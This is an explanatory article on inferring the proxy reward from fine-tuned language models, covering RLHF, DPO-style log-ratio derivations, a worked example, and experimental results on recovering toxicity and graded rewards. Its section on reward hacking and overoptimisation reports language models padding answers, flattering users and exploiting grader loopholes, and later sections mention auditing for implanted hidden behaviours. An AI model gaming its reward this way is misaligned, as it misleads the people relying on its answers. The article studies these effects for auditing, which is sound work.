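# Recovering the proxy reward rather than the designers' intent from a fine-tuned language model

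## From what designers want to what a model is trained on

A large language model writes text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt and drawing from them. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of responses with high rewards.

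The intended goal is what the designers wanted the model to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The proxy reward is the score they trained the model on, which only approximates that goal. Several methods infer from a finished model a reward function (a rule that gives every response a number) that would explain the model's behaviour. This inferred function is called a recovered reward. The general idea has an older name, inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour on the assumption that the agent pursues that reward.

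A good deal happens between the intended goal and the recovered reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the arrangement that most of this work assumes, the chain runs as follows:

intended goal → raters' judgements → preference data → reward model → policy → recovered reward

The developer pays raters to compare responses, and their recorded choices are the preference data. The reward model is a second neural network that learns to predict those choices and gives each response a numerical score. The policy is the fine-tuned language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

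Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a coarser version of this chain, made up of an ideal specification, a design specification and a revealed specification. In their example, the ideal is that a robot moves a mug without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula its designers write, which rewards keeping some distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. In these terms, a recovered reward is a revealed specification written as a function. It starts from behaviour, which is the end of the chain furthest from the ideal.

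### From the goal to a file of choices

Designers turn to raters because people can often recognise a good outcome that they could not have specified in advance (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). But the raters' labels can still differ from what the designers want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a case from OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors judged responses. When the contractors labelled training data, the researchers had them put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The researchers therefore knew that the training labels followed a different order of priorities from their own.

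The contractors also could not see where a customer would use a response, so they had to guess what the customer meant from the prompt alone. Their judgements also reflected things that nobody had put in the goal. The researchers had instructed them to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that this was partly why the finished model hedged on simple questions with clear answers. The researchers acknowledged that the model ended up with the preferences of a small group of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of the customers whose prompts they used.

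Converting a judgement into training data then discards most of it. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's training used only which response ranked higher. The contractors also recorded an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and flagged faults such as made-up facts, but the formula used to fit the reward model has no term for these, or for the contractors' reasons or degree of confidence. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money, so the data seldom shows which choices were contested.

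Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a preference label as a record of a comparison made under particular conditions, not a measurement of quality. Available datasets include the prompt, the two responses, the choice and often a timestamp, but rarely the rater's workload, hours on the task or earlier exposure to distressing material. If these conditions affect judgements at random, the effect averages out over many labels, but if they push many judgements the same way for a long time, the bias remains and ends up in the reward model. This second effect is a hypothesis with a proposed test, and nobody has yet shown it in a real preference dataset. However, averaging does not remove any steady bias among raters, whatever its cause.

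### Fitting a reward model

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Write x for a prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses to it, and r(x, y) for the score of response y. The model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

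The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Fitting goes in the other direction. The developer has the choices and needs the scores, so training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it maximises the average, over all pairs in the data, of

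log σ( r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response) ).

When the network scores the rejected response above the chosen one, this quantity is strongly negative, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. When the chosen response already scores much higher, the quantity is close to zero and training changes the scores little.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every response to that prompt changes no predicted choice. Pairwise data can therefore identify differences in reward but never its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI's researchers dealt with this by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero.

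The formula also assumes that one hidden reward explains every rater's choices, so it can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the raters strongly prefer a blunt answer and half strongly prefer a gentle one, the best-fitting difference in reward is about zero, the same as if all the raters were indifferent. Fitting a single score also decides by default whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's preference or something else. Liu and colleagues review extensions that give each rater a reliability parameter or a personal reward function, and they note that these still leave that question open.

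The reward model's scores also depend on things other than the raters' judgments. Developers generally build the reward model from a language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that it may inherit signals from the language model that are unrelated to preference, and amplify them. The reward model also has to score responses unlike any the raters compared, which requires it to extrapolate.

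### Training the policy

With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy, written π, to make the following average as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy generates to it, and E is the average over both. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to y given x, and π₀ is the reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. The first term is the reward model's score. The average of the logarithm in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. The whole second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its response probabilities away from the reference model's. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, a response that is twice as likely under the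 policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of about 0.69β each time the policy generates it.

Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far from its starting point may produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly. The penalty also makes the finished policy a blend of the reward's influence and the reference model's, so a habit can come from either. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the best possible policy under this objective has a form simple enough to solve for the reward, and several recovery methods start from that form.

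Real training departs from the formula. InstructGPT's objective had an extra term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text, because reward training alone had hurt its results on public language benchmarks. Some recent work instead sets β to zero, as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) does for rewards that come from fixed rules.

Some of the reward model's content never reaches the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* for a simplified case with one prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact calculation of each training step. If the reward is wrong only for responses that the starting model almost never writes, correcting it would barely change the trained policy over a given stretch of training. The policy can therefore contain very little information about how the reward model scored those responses. This loss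 is easy to overlook because anyone with access to the reward model can look up the scores.

### Three proxies that are easy to confuse

People use "the proxy" for a rater's judgement, for the reward model that imitates it, and for an automatic grader. They fail differently.

A rater's judgement goes wrong when the rater is fooled, careless or asked the wrong thing. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that the person watching thought it was grasping the object. A reward model can also be wrong where the raters are right, because it generalised badly from their choices. In principle, showing the raters the response in question distinguishes the two failures. If they approve of it, the fault lies with them or their instructions, and if they object, it lies with the reward model. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad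 Reputation*, calls a reward model's accuracy a proxy for a proxy, because it measures how well the model matches data that itself captures people's preferences incompletely.

An automatic grader involves no raters, so the chain is shorter, from intended goal to grader to policy. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists the common kinds: an answer checker, a rule-based evaluator, or tests that run the model's code. Such a grader is consistent, cheap to run, and free of the noise in human choices, but it covers only what somebody thought to check. Shang and colleagues note that graders for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, while a set of tests for a program is always incomplete. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when a fixed pass/fail grader accepts both a correct response and one that exploits a loophole, the reward does not favor the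 correct one.

A developer can also use a language model instead of people to compare responses, then either fit a reward model to its choices or use its scores directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy's target in this case as a compression of another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

Strictly, the proxy reward is whichever of these produced the reward scores during training. For InstructGPT that was the reward model, and the contractors' choices between responses affected the policy only through it. The contractors also influenced the policy more directly, by writing the example answers on which OpenAI fine-tuned the model before any reward training. That fine-tuned model then served as the reference model.

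### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who earns marks for homework by copying a classmate's answers. Copying raises the student's marks, which are the proxy, without producing the learning the teacher wanted.

Overoptimisation is training against a proxy reward past the point where the intended goal stops improving. Suppose the teacher gives more and more weight to the homework mark. At first the students study harder and learn more. Beyond some point they put the extra effort into copying, and marks keep rising while learning levels off or declines. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.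 An overoptimised model may score very well on new examples too, but the score is a poor measure of the intended goal. Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition under which hacking occurs only if pursuing the proxy worsens performance on the true objective. A student who copies answers but would have learned nothing anyway is not hacking in that sense. The looser definition, which drops this condition, is more useful for studying recovered rewards because a habit that the score favoured can show up in the policy whether or not it made the answers worse. Measured cases in language models include padded answers and flattery of the user. An error in the proxy may also do no damage, because the model may never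 come across it in training, just as students cannot exploit a mistake in the answer key that they never discover.

### The object behind a recovered reward

Suppose a researcher reconstructs a reward from the policy, and perhaps the reference model. The new function scores responses, as the reward model did, and it may well rank honest answers above dishonest ones. The researcher could easily mistake it for a description of what the designers wanted.

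Several other readings fit the same facts. The recovered function could match the reward model, the only object in the RLHF chain whose scores trained the policy. It could come closer to the raters' judgements, if the reward model departs from them only on outputs that never came up in training. Or it could describe only the policy, including habits from the reference model and the effects of unfinished training, and match nothing earlier in the chain. A model trained with an automatic grader has no raters, so the candidates are the grader, the goal behind it and the policy.

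These readings can agree over a wide range of ordinary responses, but they differ where some link in the chain failed, for instance on a confident wrong answer that raters liked or a program that passes its tests but does not work. Absolute scores do not help distinguish the readings, because a choice between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference in their rewards. The question is therefore whether a reward recovered from the policy ranks two responses to the same prompt according to the intended goal, the raters' judgments, the proxy reward, or the policy alone.

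## How a reward is computed back from a tuned model

The KL-penalised objective above has a single best policy, and rearranging the formula for that policy lets one compute a reward from the probabilities of two models.

### The log-ratio

For a single prompt, with π(y) short for π(y|x), that objective is a sum over every possible response y:

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. With it, the best policy keeps some probability on everything the reference model might write. To get it, multiply each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

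π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

When β is small, slight differences in reward produce large differences in probability.

To see that no policy beats this one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z

Then substitute the right-hand side for r(y) in the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

β · log Z − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π\*(y) )

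The policy has no effect on β · log Z. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The total is therefore largest when π equals π\*.

The line that gives r(y) is also the recovery formula. Anyone who can obtain both models' probabilities for a response can compute β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), usually called the log-ratio or implicit reward. It equals the reward minus β · log Z. Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt and so drops out of any comparison between two of them:

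r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · [ log( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) ]

Z is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt, so we can't tell from the log-ratio whether a good answer to one question earned more reward than a good answer to another. Developers also don't always publish β, but a wrong guess multiplies every reward difference by the same factor and leaves the ranking of answers to the same prompt unchanged.

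The formula for the best policy is older than its use in language models. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) cites versions from 2010 onwards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made the formula widely known by using it to train models. The method, usually shortened to DPO, replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-ratio. Since the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, Z cancels, and a developer can adjust the policy until its log-ratios predict the raters' choices. DPO therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Recovery applies the same identity after training, to a policy that some other procedure may have produced.

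### A worked example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses: correct and short, correct and long, wrong and short, and wrong and long. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. The designers want correct answers, so the intended reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The raters favored long responses, so the proxy reward is the intended reward plus 0.5 for any long response. The penalty strength β is 0.5.

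Dividing each proxy reward by 0.5 and taking the exponential gives the factors in the third column below. The reference probabilities are equal, so the trained policy's probability for a response is its factor divided by 31.19, the sum of all four factors.

| Response | Proxy reward | exp(reward/β) | Trained policy | β × log(policy/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.237 | −0.027 |
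| Correct, long | 1.5 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 0.473 |
| Wrong, short | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | −1.027 |
| Wrong, long | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.087 | −0.527 |

An investigator would compute the last column from the two models without seeing the proxy reward. In that column, the long response scores exactly 0.5 higher than the short one, whether both are correct or both are wrong, and correct responses score exactly 1 higher than wrong ones of the same length. Adding the constant β · log Z, here 1.027, to each entry gives the proxy reward.

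Training on the intended reward would have given each correct response a probability of 0.44 and each wrong one 0.06. That model would have been right 88% of the time, the same as the model trained on the proxy, so an accuracy test would not detect the difference. The bonus raised the share of long responses from 50% to 73%. The log-ratio reveals the length bonus and gives its correct size. But the same subtraction produces both the 1 for correctness and the 0.5 for length, and nothing in the result shows that the first was intended and the second was a mistake.

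The recovery is exact because training reached the optimum and the investigator compared the policy with the right reference model. The second condition is easy to get wrong. Suppose the investigator has only an earlier version of the model, which gave 0.4 to each short response and 0.1 to each long one, and some intermediate training brought these to 0.25 before the reward training began. The length bonus computed from the log-ratio against the earlier version is 1.19, and the extra 0.69 comes from the intermediate training rather than the proxy reward. This situation is common with public models. Mitchell and colleagues compared Llama-2-chat with the Llama-2 base model, but Llama-2-chat had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so their log-ratio covers both.

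### Real responses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) writes the log-ratio as the sum, over all tokens, of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Computing it takes one pass of the finished text through each model, without generating new text or listing alternative responses. In the small Llama and Qwen models that the paper tested, the log-ratio had a strong linear correlation with an explicit reward.

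The sum also gives each token a share of the reward, which helps show where in a response the two models differ. But a reward model in RLHF normally scores the whole response, so a token near the beginning can have a large share simply because it makes a high-scoring ending more likely. For example, an opening word such as "Sorry" might get most of the reward for a refusal.

### A reward between almost any two models

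The derivation started from a reward and arrived at a policy. But the log-ratio can be computed whether or not there was a reward to begin with. Take any two models π₁ and π₂ and define

r(y) = β · log( π₂(y) / π₁(y) )

With π₁ as the reference model, we can find the best policy for this reward by multiplying π₁(y) by the exponential of r(y)/β, then dividing by Z. The exponential is π₂(y)/π₁(y), so the product is π₂(y). These probabilities already sum to one, so Z is 1 and the best policy is π₂. Any model is therefore the optimal result of KL-penalised training from any other model, for a reward we can write down afterwards, provided the starting model gives some probability to everything the final model might write. Language models that share a set of tokens meet this condition fairly easily, since they seldom rule any token out completely.

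Mitchell and colleagues relied on this. One of their models was Vicuna, which its developers had tuned to imitate conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared publicly. No reward model or rater scored Vicuna's responses during that training, yet its log-ratio against the original Llama model is still mathematically a valid reward function.

The researchers also used the log-ratio to imitate tuning a larger model, by adding the log-ratio of a small tuned model to the log-probabilities of a much larger untuned one. In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives a place as the answer, but the wrong city. The large untuned model has the facts but gives high probability to his year of birth. Combining them produces the right city. Across three model families, this method recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned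 model has over a small one. The log-ratio can therefore be a good record of what tuning changed, and can be applied to other models, even when it doesn't represent any score.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about token-by-token generation, supervised fine-tuning on example responses is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The reward recovered from such a model can therefore be interpreted as the one that would explain why the people who wrote the examples chose those words, although no one used it as a score in training.

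In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to two models with no common training history. They asked what reward would turn the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B into the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked 85,517 single tokens as possible answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

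"Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. A pair of asterisks, the Markdown code for bold type, scored lowest, at −0.51, and "Love" was second lowest, at −0.39. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, across different model sizes, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was in the bottom two.

That is good evidence of a stable difference between the two families, but not that anybody rewarded Llama for talking about freedom or that a reward of this shape ever existed. This is clear from the asterisks, the largest negative item in the "reward", which reflect a formatting habit. The score also covers only the first token of what the model would have written, and several of the top tokens, such as "That" and "Un", are just the start of a longer word or phrase.

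An investigator cannot infer how a model was trained from the fact that a reward can be recovered from it. To read that reward as an estimate of the proxy reward, the investigator must know from another source that the developer trained the model on a reward with a KL penalty, and must have the model that this training started from.

### Keeping rare tokens from dominating

Christian and colleagues did not rank the tokens by the plain log-ratio, because that ranking is mostly noise. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a ratio of a thousand, and so a log-ratio of 6.9. A token that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 1.1, though anybody using the two models would notice the difference. There are tens of thousands of tokens that neither model would ever produce as an answer, and meaningless ratios between their tiny probabilities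 fill the extremes of the list.

Their remedy is to multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If p is a token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second, the score is

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The billion-to-one token now scores about 0.0000000035, and the token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.44. A token counts if at least one of the models is reasonably likely to produce it.

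The researchers tested this on a change they had made themselves. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best or greatest thing with one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". Then they compared the tuned model with the original on nine prompts held out of training, using eight candidate scores. When the prompts had the same chat formatting as in training, four of the scores, including the mixture-weighted one, ranked all ten words in the top ten. Without that formatting, the mixture-weighted score did as well as one weighted by the tuned model's probability alone. The researchers preferred the mixture because it treats the two models alike, so swapping them only reverses the ranking. The change was strong, with 50 passes over the training data, so the test shows that the score can find an obvious shift in one-word answers, but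 the score might miss a faint one.

The weighting distorts the size of reward differences, as the four-response example shows. The proxy reward gave correct and wrong responses the same length bonus, but under the mixture weighting the gap between long and short is 0.44 for correct responses and 0.11 for wrong ones. The bonus looks four times larger for correct responses because the model gives those more often. The weighted score is good for finding differences that a user would notice, but it no longer solves the training formula. For responses of reasonable probability, the plain log-ratio is a better measure of a bonus's size.

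*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses a cutoff for the same problem. It discards any token whose probability under the tuned model is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, then generates text by favouring tokens with a high log-ratio. This works for generating text, but an audit using the same cutoff would miss tokens that tuning had pushed almost to zero, and suppressed answers are often what an auditor wants to find. The mixture weighting keeps such a token as long as it was likely under the reference model.

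Another way to use the log-ratio is to amplify it and read the text the model then generates. Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposed this method in 2025 and called it model diff amplification. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token before converting these scores into probabilities. Goodfire enlarges the difference between the logits before and after post-training (the tuning that follows pretraining) and samples from the result. Behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary testing can then appear often enough for someone to notice. The output is unscored text that a person has to interpret.

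### What each method needs and what it gives

All of this requires token probabilities from both models. Outsiders often can't get them, because the company either offers its model only through a chat interface or never released the reference model. Other methods use different evidence and produce different kinds of output.

| Evidence | What the investigator must have | What the method produces |
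|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Both models' token probabilities for the same text | A score for any response, with no further training |
| Samples | Responses from both models to the same prompts, and a network to turn text into features or scores | A separate reward function, or a distribution over many |
| Activations | The numbers inside the tuned model as it processes text, and usually the same for a second model | An estimate of the training feedback, or words and features that describe a change |
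| Weights | All the parameters of both models | A reduced version of the change that tuning made |

Samples from the two models can replace their probabilities in estimating the log-ratio. Suppose you are shown two responses to a prompt, y₁ and y₂, and must guess which came from the tuned model and which from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y₁ came from the tuned model is σ of the difference between the two responses' log-ratios (with β set to 1). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the log-ratio as the score. In the four-response example, given a long correct answer and a short wrong one, the chance that the long correct one came from the tuned model is 95%. A network that learns from samples alone to make such guesses well has to learn something close to the log-ratio.

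*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrastive method of this kind, which needs only responses from the two models and produces a reward network that runs without either of them. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also starts from paired responses, but passes them through a fixed text encoder and produces a Bayesian distribution over reward functions, whose spread shows how uncertain the reward remains given the data. The max-margin method in *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) needs more than responses. It takes its features from the base model's hidden states, so the investigator must be able to run that model and read those states. It also pairs non-toxic responses from the tuned model with toxic ones from the base model, so the investigator must know in advance to look for toxicity.

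A separate reward network handles unfamiliar wording better than the log-ratio does. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares the log-ratio with reward models that score a response from a network's hidden representation of it. The log-ratio depends on the particular tokens, so training that raises it for one response may lower it for another that means the same but shares few words. A network that works from hidden representations is less prone to this. The better choice depends on the purpose. If the policy favours one phrasing over its paraphrase, the log-ratio describes the policy correctly, but a network that scores the two similarly may still give a better estimate of the reward used to train the policy.

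Some methods estimate the reward from a model's activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tuned small models to write positive film reviews, using a reward taken from a dictionary of words that people had rated for sentiment. They then ran sets of three sentences through a tuned model, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and treated the distance between its activations for the neutral sentence and for each of the others as the model's implied feedback. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict this distance from the activations, and put its predictions on the same scale as the original reward to compare them. Of the methods that use activations, this one comes closest to recovering a reward. However, the investigator has to know what the training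 rewarded to write the three-sentence sets, so the method is better suited to checking whether a model learned a known reward than to discovering an unknown one.

Most work on activations and weights produces no reward. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two unrelated models, as Christian and colleagues did, but used the models' activations. They trained a network to describe the activations of Llama and the Chinese model Qwen with a single dictionary of features, part of which was reserved for each model. The features specific to Llama included one for American exceptionalism, and those specific to Qwen included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening a feature changed the model's answers accordingly. In artificial data with known differences, reserving part of the dictionary found more of the true differences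 but generally also more false ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) subtracts one model's weights from the other's and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference, to isolate behaviour that someone has deliberately implanted.

These methods can be used without a starting hypothesis, unlike the sentence sets of Marks and colleagues. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged the difference between the tuned and original models' activations across 10,000 ordinary texts, at each of the first five tokens, and translated the results into words. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the tuning as agents that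 could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

However, all 33 models in that study had been trained narrowly on a single theme. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually covers a wide range of prompts, so there is little reason to expect its reward to show up as clearly.

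## How closely experiments have recovered the proxy reward

Researchers can check a recovered reward only if they have the original, and companies rarely publish their reward functions. In these experiments, researchers therefore choose a reward function themselves, use it to fine-tune a public language model, reconstruct a reward from the tuned model, and compare the reconstruction with the original.

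Researchers can compare the recovered reward with the proxy reward by scoring the same responses with both and counting how often they agree. They can also train the untuned model on the recovered reward, using the original settings, and check whether it behaves like the first tuned model.

### An early attempt with activations

In 2023, Marks and colleagues tried to recover the reward from activations, using the three-sentence sets and probes described above. In their film-review experiment, they compared the recovered word ratings with the originals using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.02 and 0.09 for the three models, and even at 0.09 the two rankings put only about 55% of word pairs in the same order. "Precious", which people had rated 2.7 on a scale from −4 to 4, had a recovered rating of −0.81 in one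 model.

The probes did better at telling positive from negative. They got the sign right for 76% to 92% of the words, and reached at least 99.8% accuracy on two other tasks in which the feedback was only positive or negative. But the method measures a distance between activations, which has no sign, and the researchers made the distance negative for the negative examples. The high accuracy therefore shows that the activations differ between pleasant and unpleasant text, which is probably true of an untuned model too.

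### Telling toxic text from clean text

Joselowitz and colleagues (posted 2024, published 2025) worked from the tuned model's responses instead. In their first demonstration, a model completed sentences with an adjective. A simple rule set the reward at about +0.5 for an adjective on a non-toxic list and about −0.5 for one on a toxic list. Before training, 151 of 500 adjectives were on the toxic list. Afterwards none were, and 499 were on the non-toxic list. Used as a classifier, the recovered reward identified 92% of the target class (recall 0.92), but 27% of what it identified did not belong to that class (precision 0.73).

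The main experiments used two models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The original reward was a toxicity classifier, a network trained on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The max-margin fit chooses weights for features of the model's hidden state so that the tuned model's non-toxic responses score as far as possible above the base model's toxic ones. In the 2024 version, each point of difference between a pair's scores counts twice as much when the toxic response scores higher.

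This kind of fit identifies what training favoured but can get the relative weights wrong. In the four-response example, training raised the share of correct responses from 50% to 88% and the share of long ones from 50% to 73%. A max-margin fit with a feature for each and a cap on the sum of the squared weights would weight correctness and length in proportion to those gains, or about 1.65 to 1. The proxy reward weights them 2 to 1.

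In the 2024 version, the best rewards recovered over many runs correctly classified 80.40% of human-labelled comments for the 70M model and 78.20% for the 410M model. Accuracy across runs with identical settings ranged from below 30% to above 80% for the 70M model and from about 30% to 70% for the 410M model, and the researchers found no consistent pattern in which run did best. The published version gives separate rates for toxic and non-toxic comments, which average about 75% for the 70M model and 85% for the 410M model.

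These accuracies measure agreement with people's labels, though, not with the classifier that provided the training reward. The 410M reward agreed with that classifier on 72.0% of the test comments. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the classifier labeled only about 36% of the comments toxic, so a function that labeled every comment non-toxic would have agreed with it about 64% of the time.

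The study's control rewards came from models whose toxicity had barely fallen during reinforcement learning. The reward recovered from the failed 70M model scored a polite notice at about 424 and an abusive comment at about 426, and classed everything as non-toxic. The reward from the failed 410M model identified only 18.4% of the toxic comments. These failures are evidence that the successful fits depended on a real change in the tuned model's behaviour, since the method could not find toxicity where training had changed little.

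Even a successful fit could be very sensitive to wording. The original classifier scored a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article at 5.21 and a paraphrase of it at 5.28. The 410M recovered reward scored them at 18.28 and 7.75.

The retraining results in the 2024 version also differed by model size. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the measured probability of toxicity for the 70M model fell from 12.38% to 4.13% after training with the original reward and to 3.49% with the recovered one. The recovered reward produced a less toxic model, but it did not exactly reproduce the original reward's effect. For the 410M model, the original reward left almost no improvement to reproduce, lowering the figure only from 23.65% to 23.49%, while the recovered reward raised it to 24.71%.

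### Picking out the tuned model's response

A toxicity classifier gives an almost yes-or-no reward. Beigi and colleagues tried to recover graded reward models, in the first stage of a system that then looks for signs of reward hacking in the result. For each prompt, they put one response from the tuned model in a set with four from the reference model. A network gives each of the five a score R, and these scores determine the probability that a given response came from the tuned model:

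P(response i is the tuned model's) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

Training adjusts the network to raise this probability for the response that came from the tuned model. Random guessing would pick that response one time in five.

This extends the earlier two-response guess to five responses. If response i is the tuned model's, the probability of getting this particular set is π(yᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ) times the product of all five responses' reference probabilities. That product is the same whichever response came from the tuned model, so only the ratio matters. If training has brought the policy to its optimum, the network therefore does best when its scores equal r/β plus any constant for that prompt. If a set contained each response from the four-response example once, the probability that the long correct one came from the tuned model would be 20.09/31.19, or 64%.

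The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B separately against five existing reward models and ran each experiment three times. Their measures included the rank correlation between the original and recovered rewards, and the overlap between the top 10% of responses under each. They also retrained the reference model on the recovered reward and had GPT-4 choose between the retrained model's responses and those of the model tuned on the original reward. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 chose each model equally often.

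| Original reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Overlap in top 10% | Retrained policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

In their introduction, the researchers report a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration and win rates within two points of 50%, but their tables show correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and win rates of 45.8% to 49.2%. This is still the closest recovery of a graded reward in these studies, although the recovered reward reverses the order of about one pair in seven. The high overlap in the top 10% matters because reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards high-scoring responses, where errors would do the most damage.

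More training data and larger networks improved the correlation only up to a point. It rose from 0.79 with 5,000 training pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, but doubling the data to 100,000 pairs did not improve it further. Enlarging the network from 98 million to 210 million parameters also left it at 0.89. The researchers suggest that the limit at that point is how much information the two models' responses contain.

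In a separate comparison of training methods, the original reward model gave average scores of 2.15 to the untuned model, 4.55 to the tuned model, and 4.41 to the policy retrained on the recovered reward. Retraining therefore reproduced 94% of the gain from the original tuning. The retrained policy's KL divergence from the tuned model was 0.024, which the researchers treat as very small, but the untuned model's divergence was only 0.0458. Retraining thus closed only about half of the measured distance, which is possible because two policies can earn similar rewards with noticeably different text.

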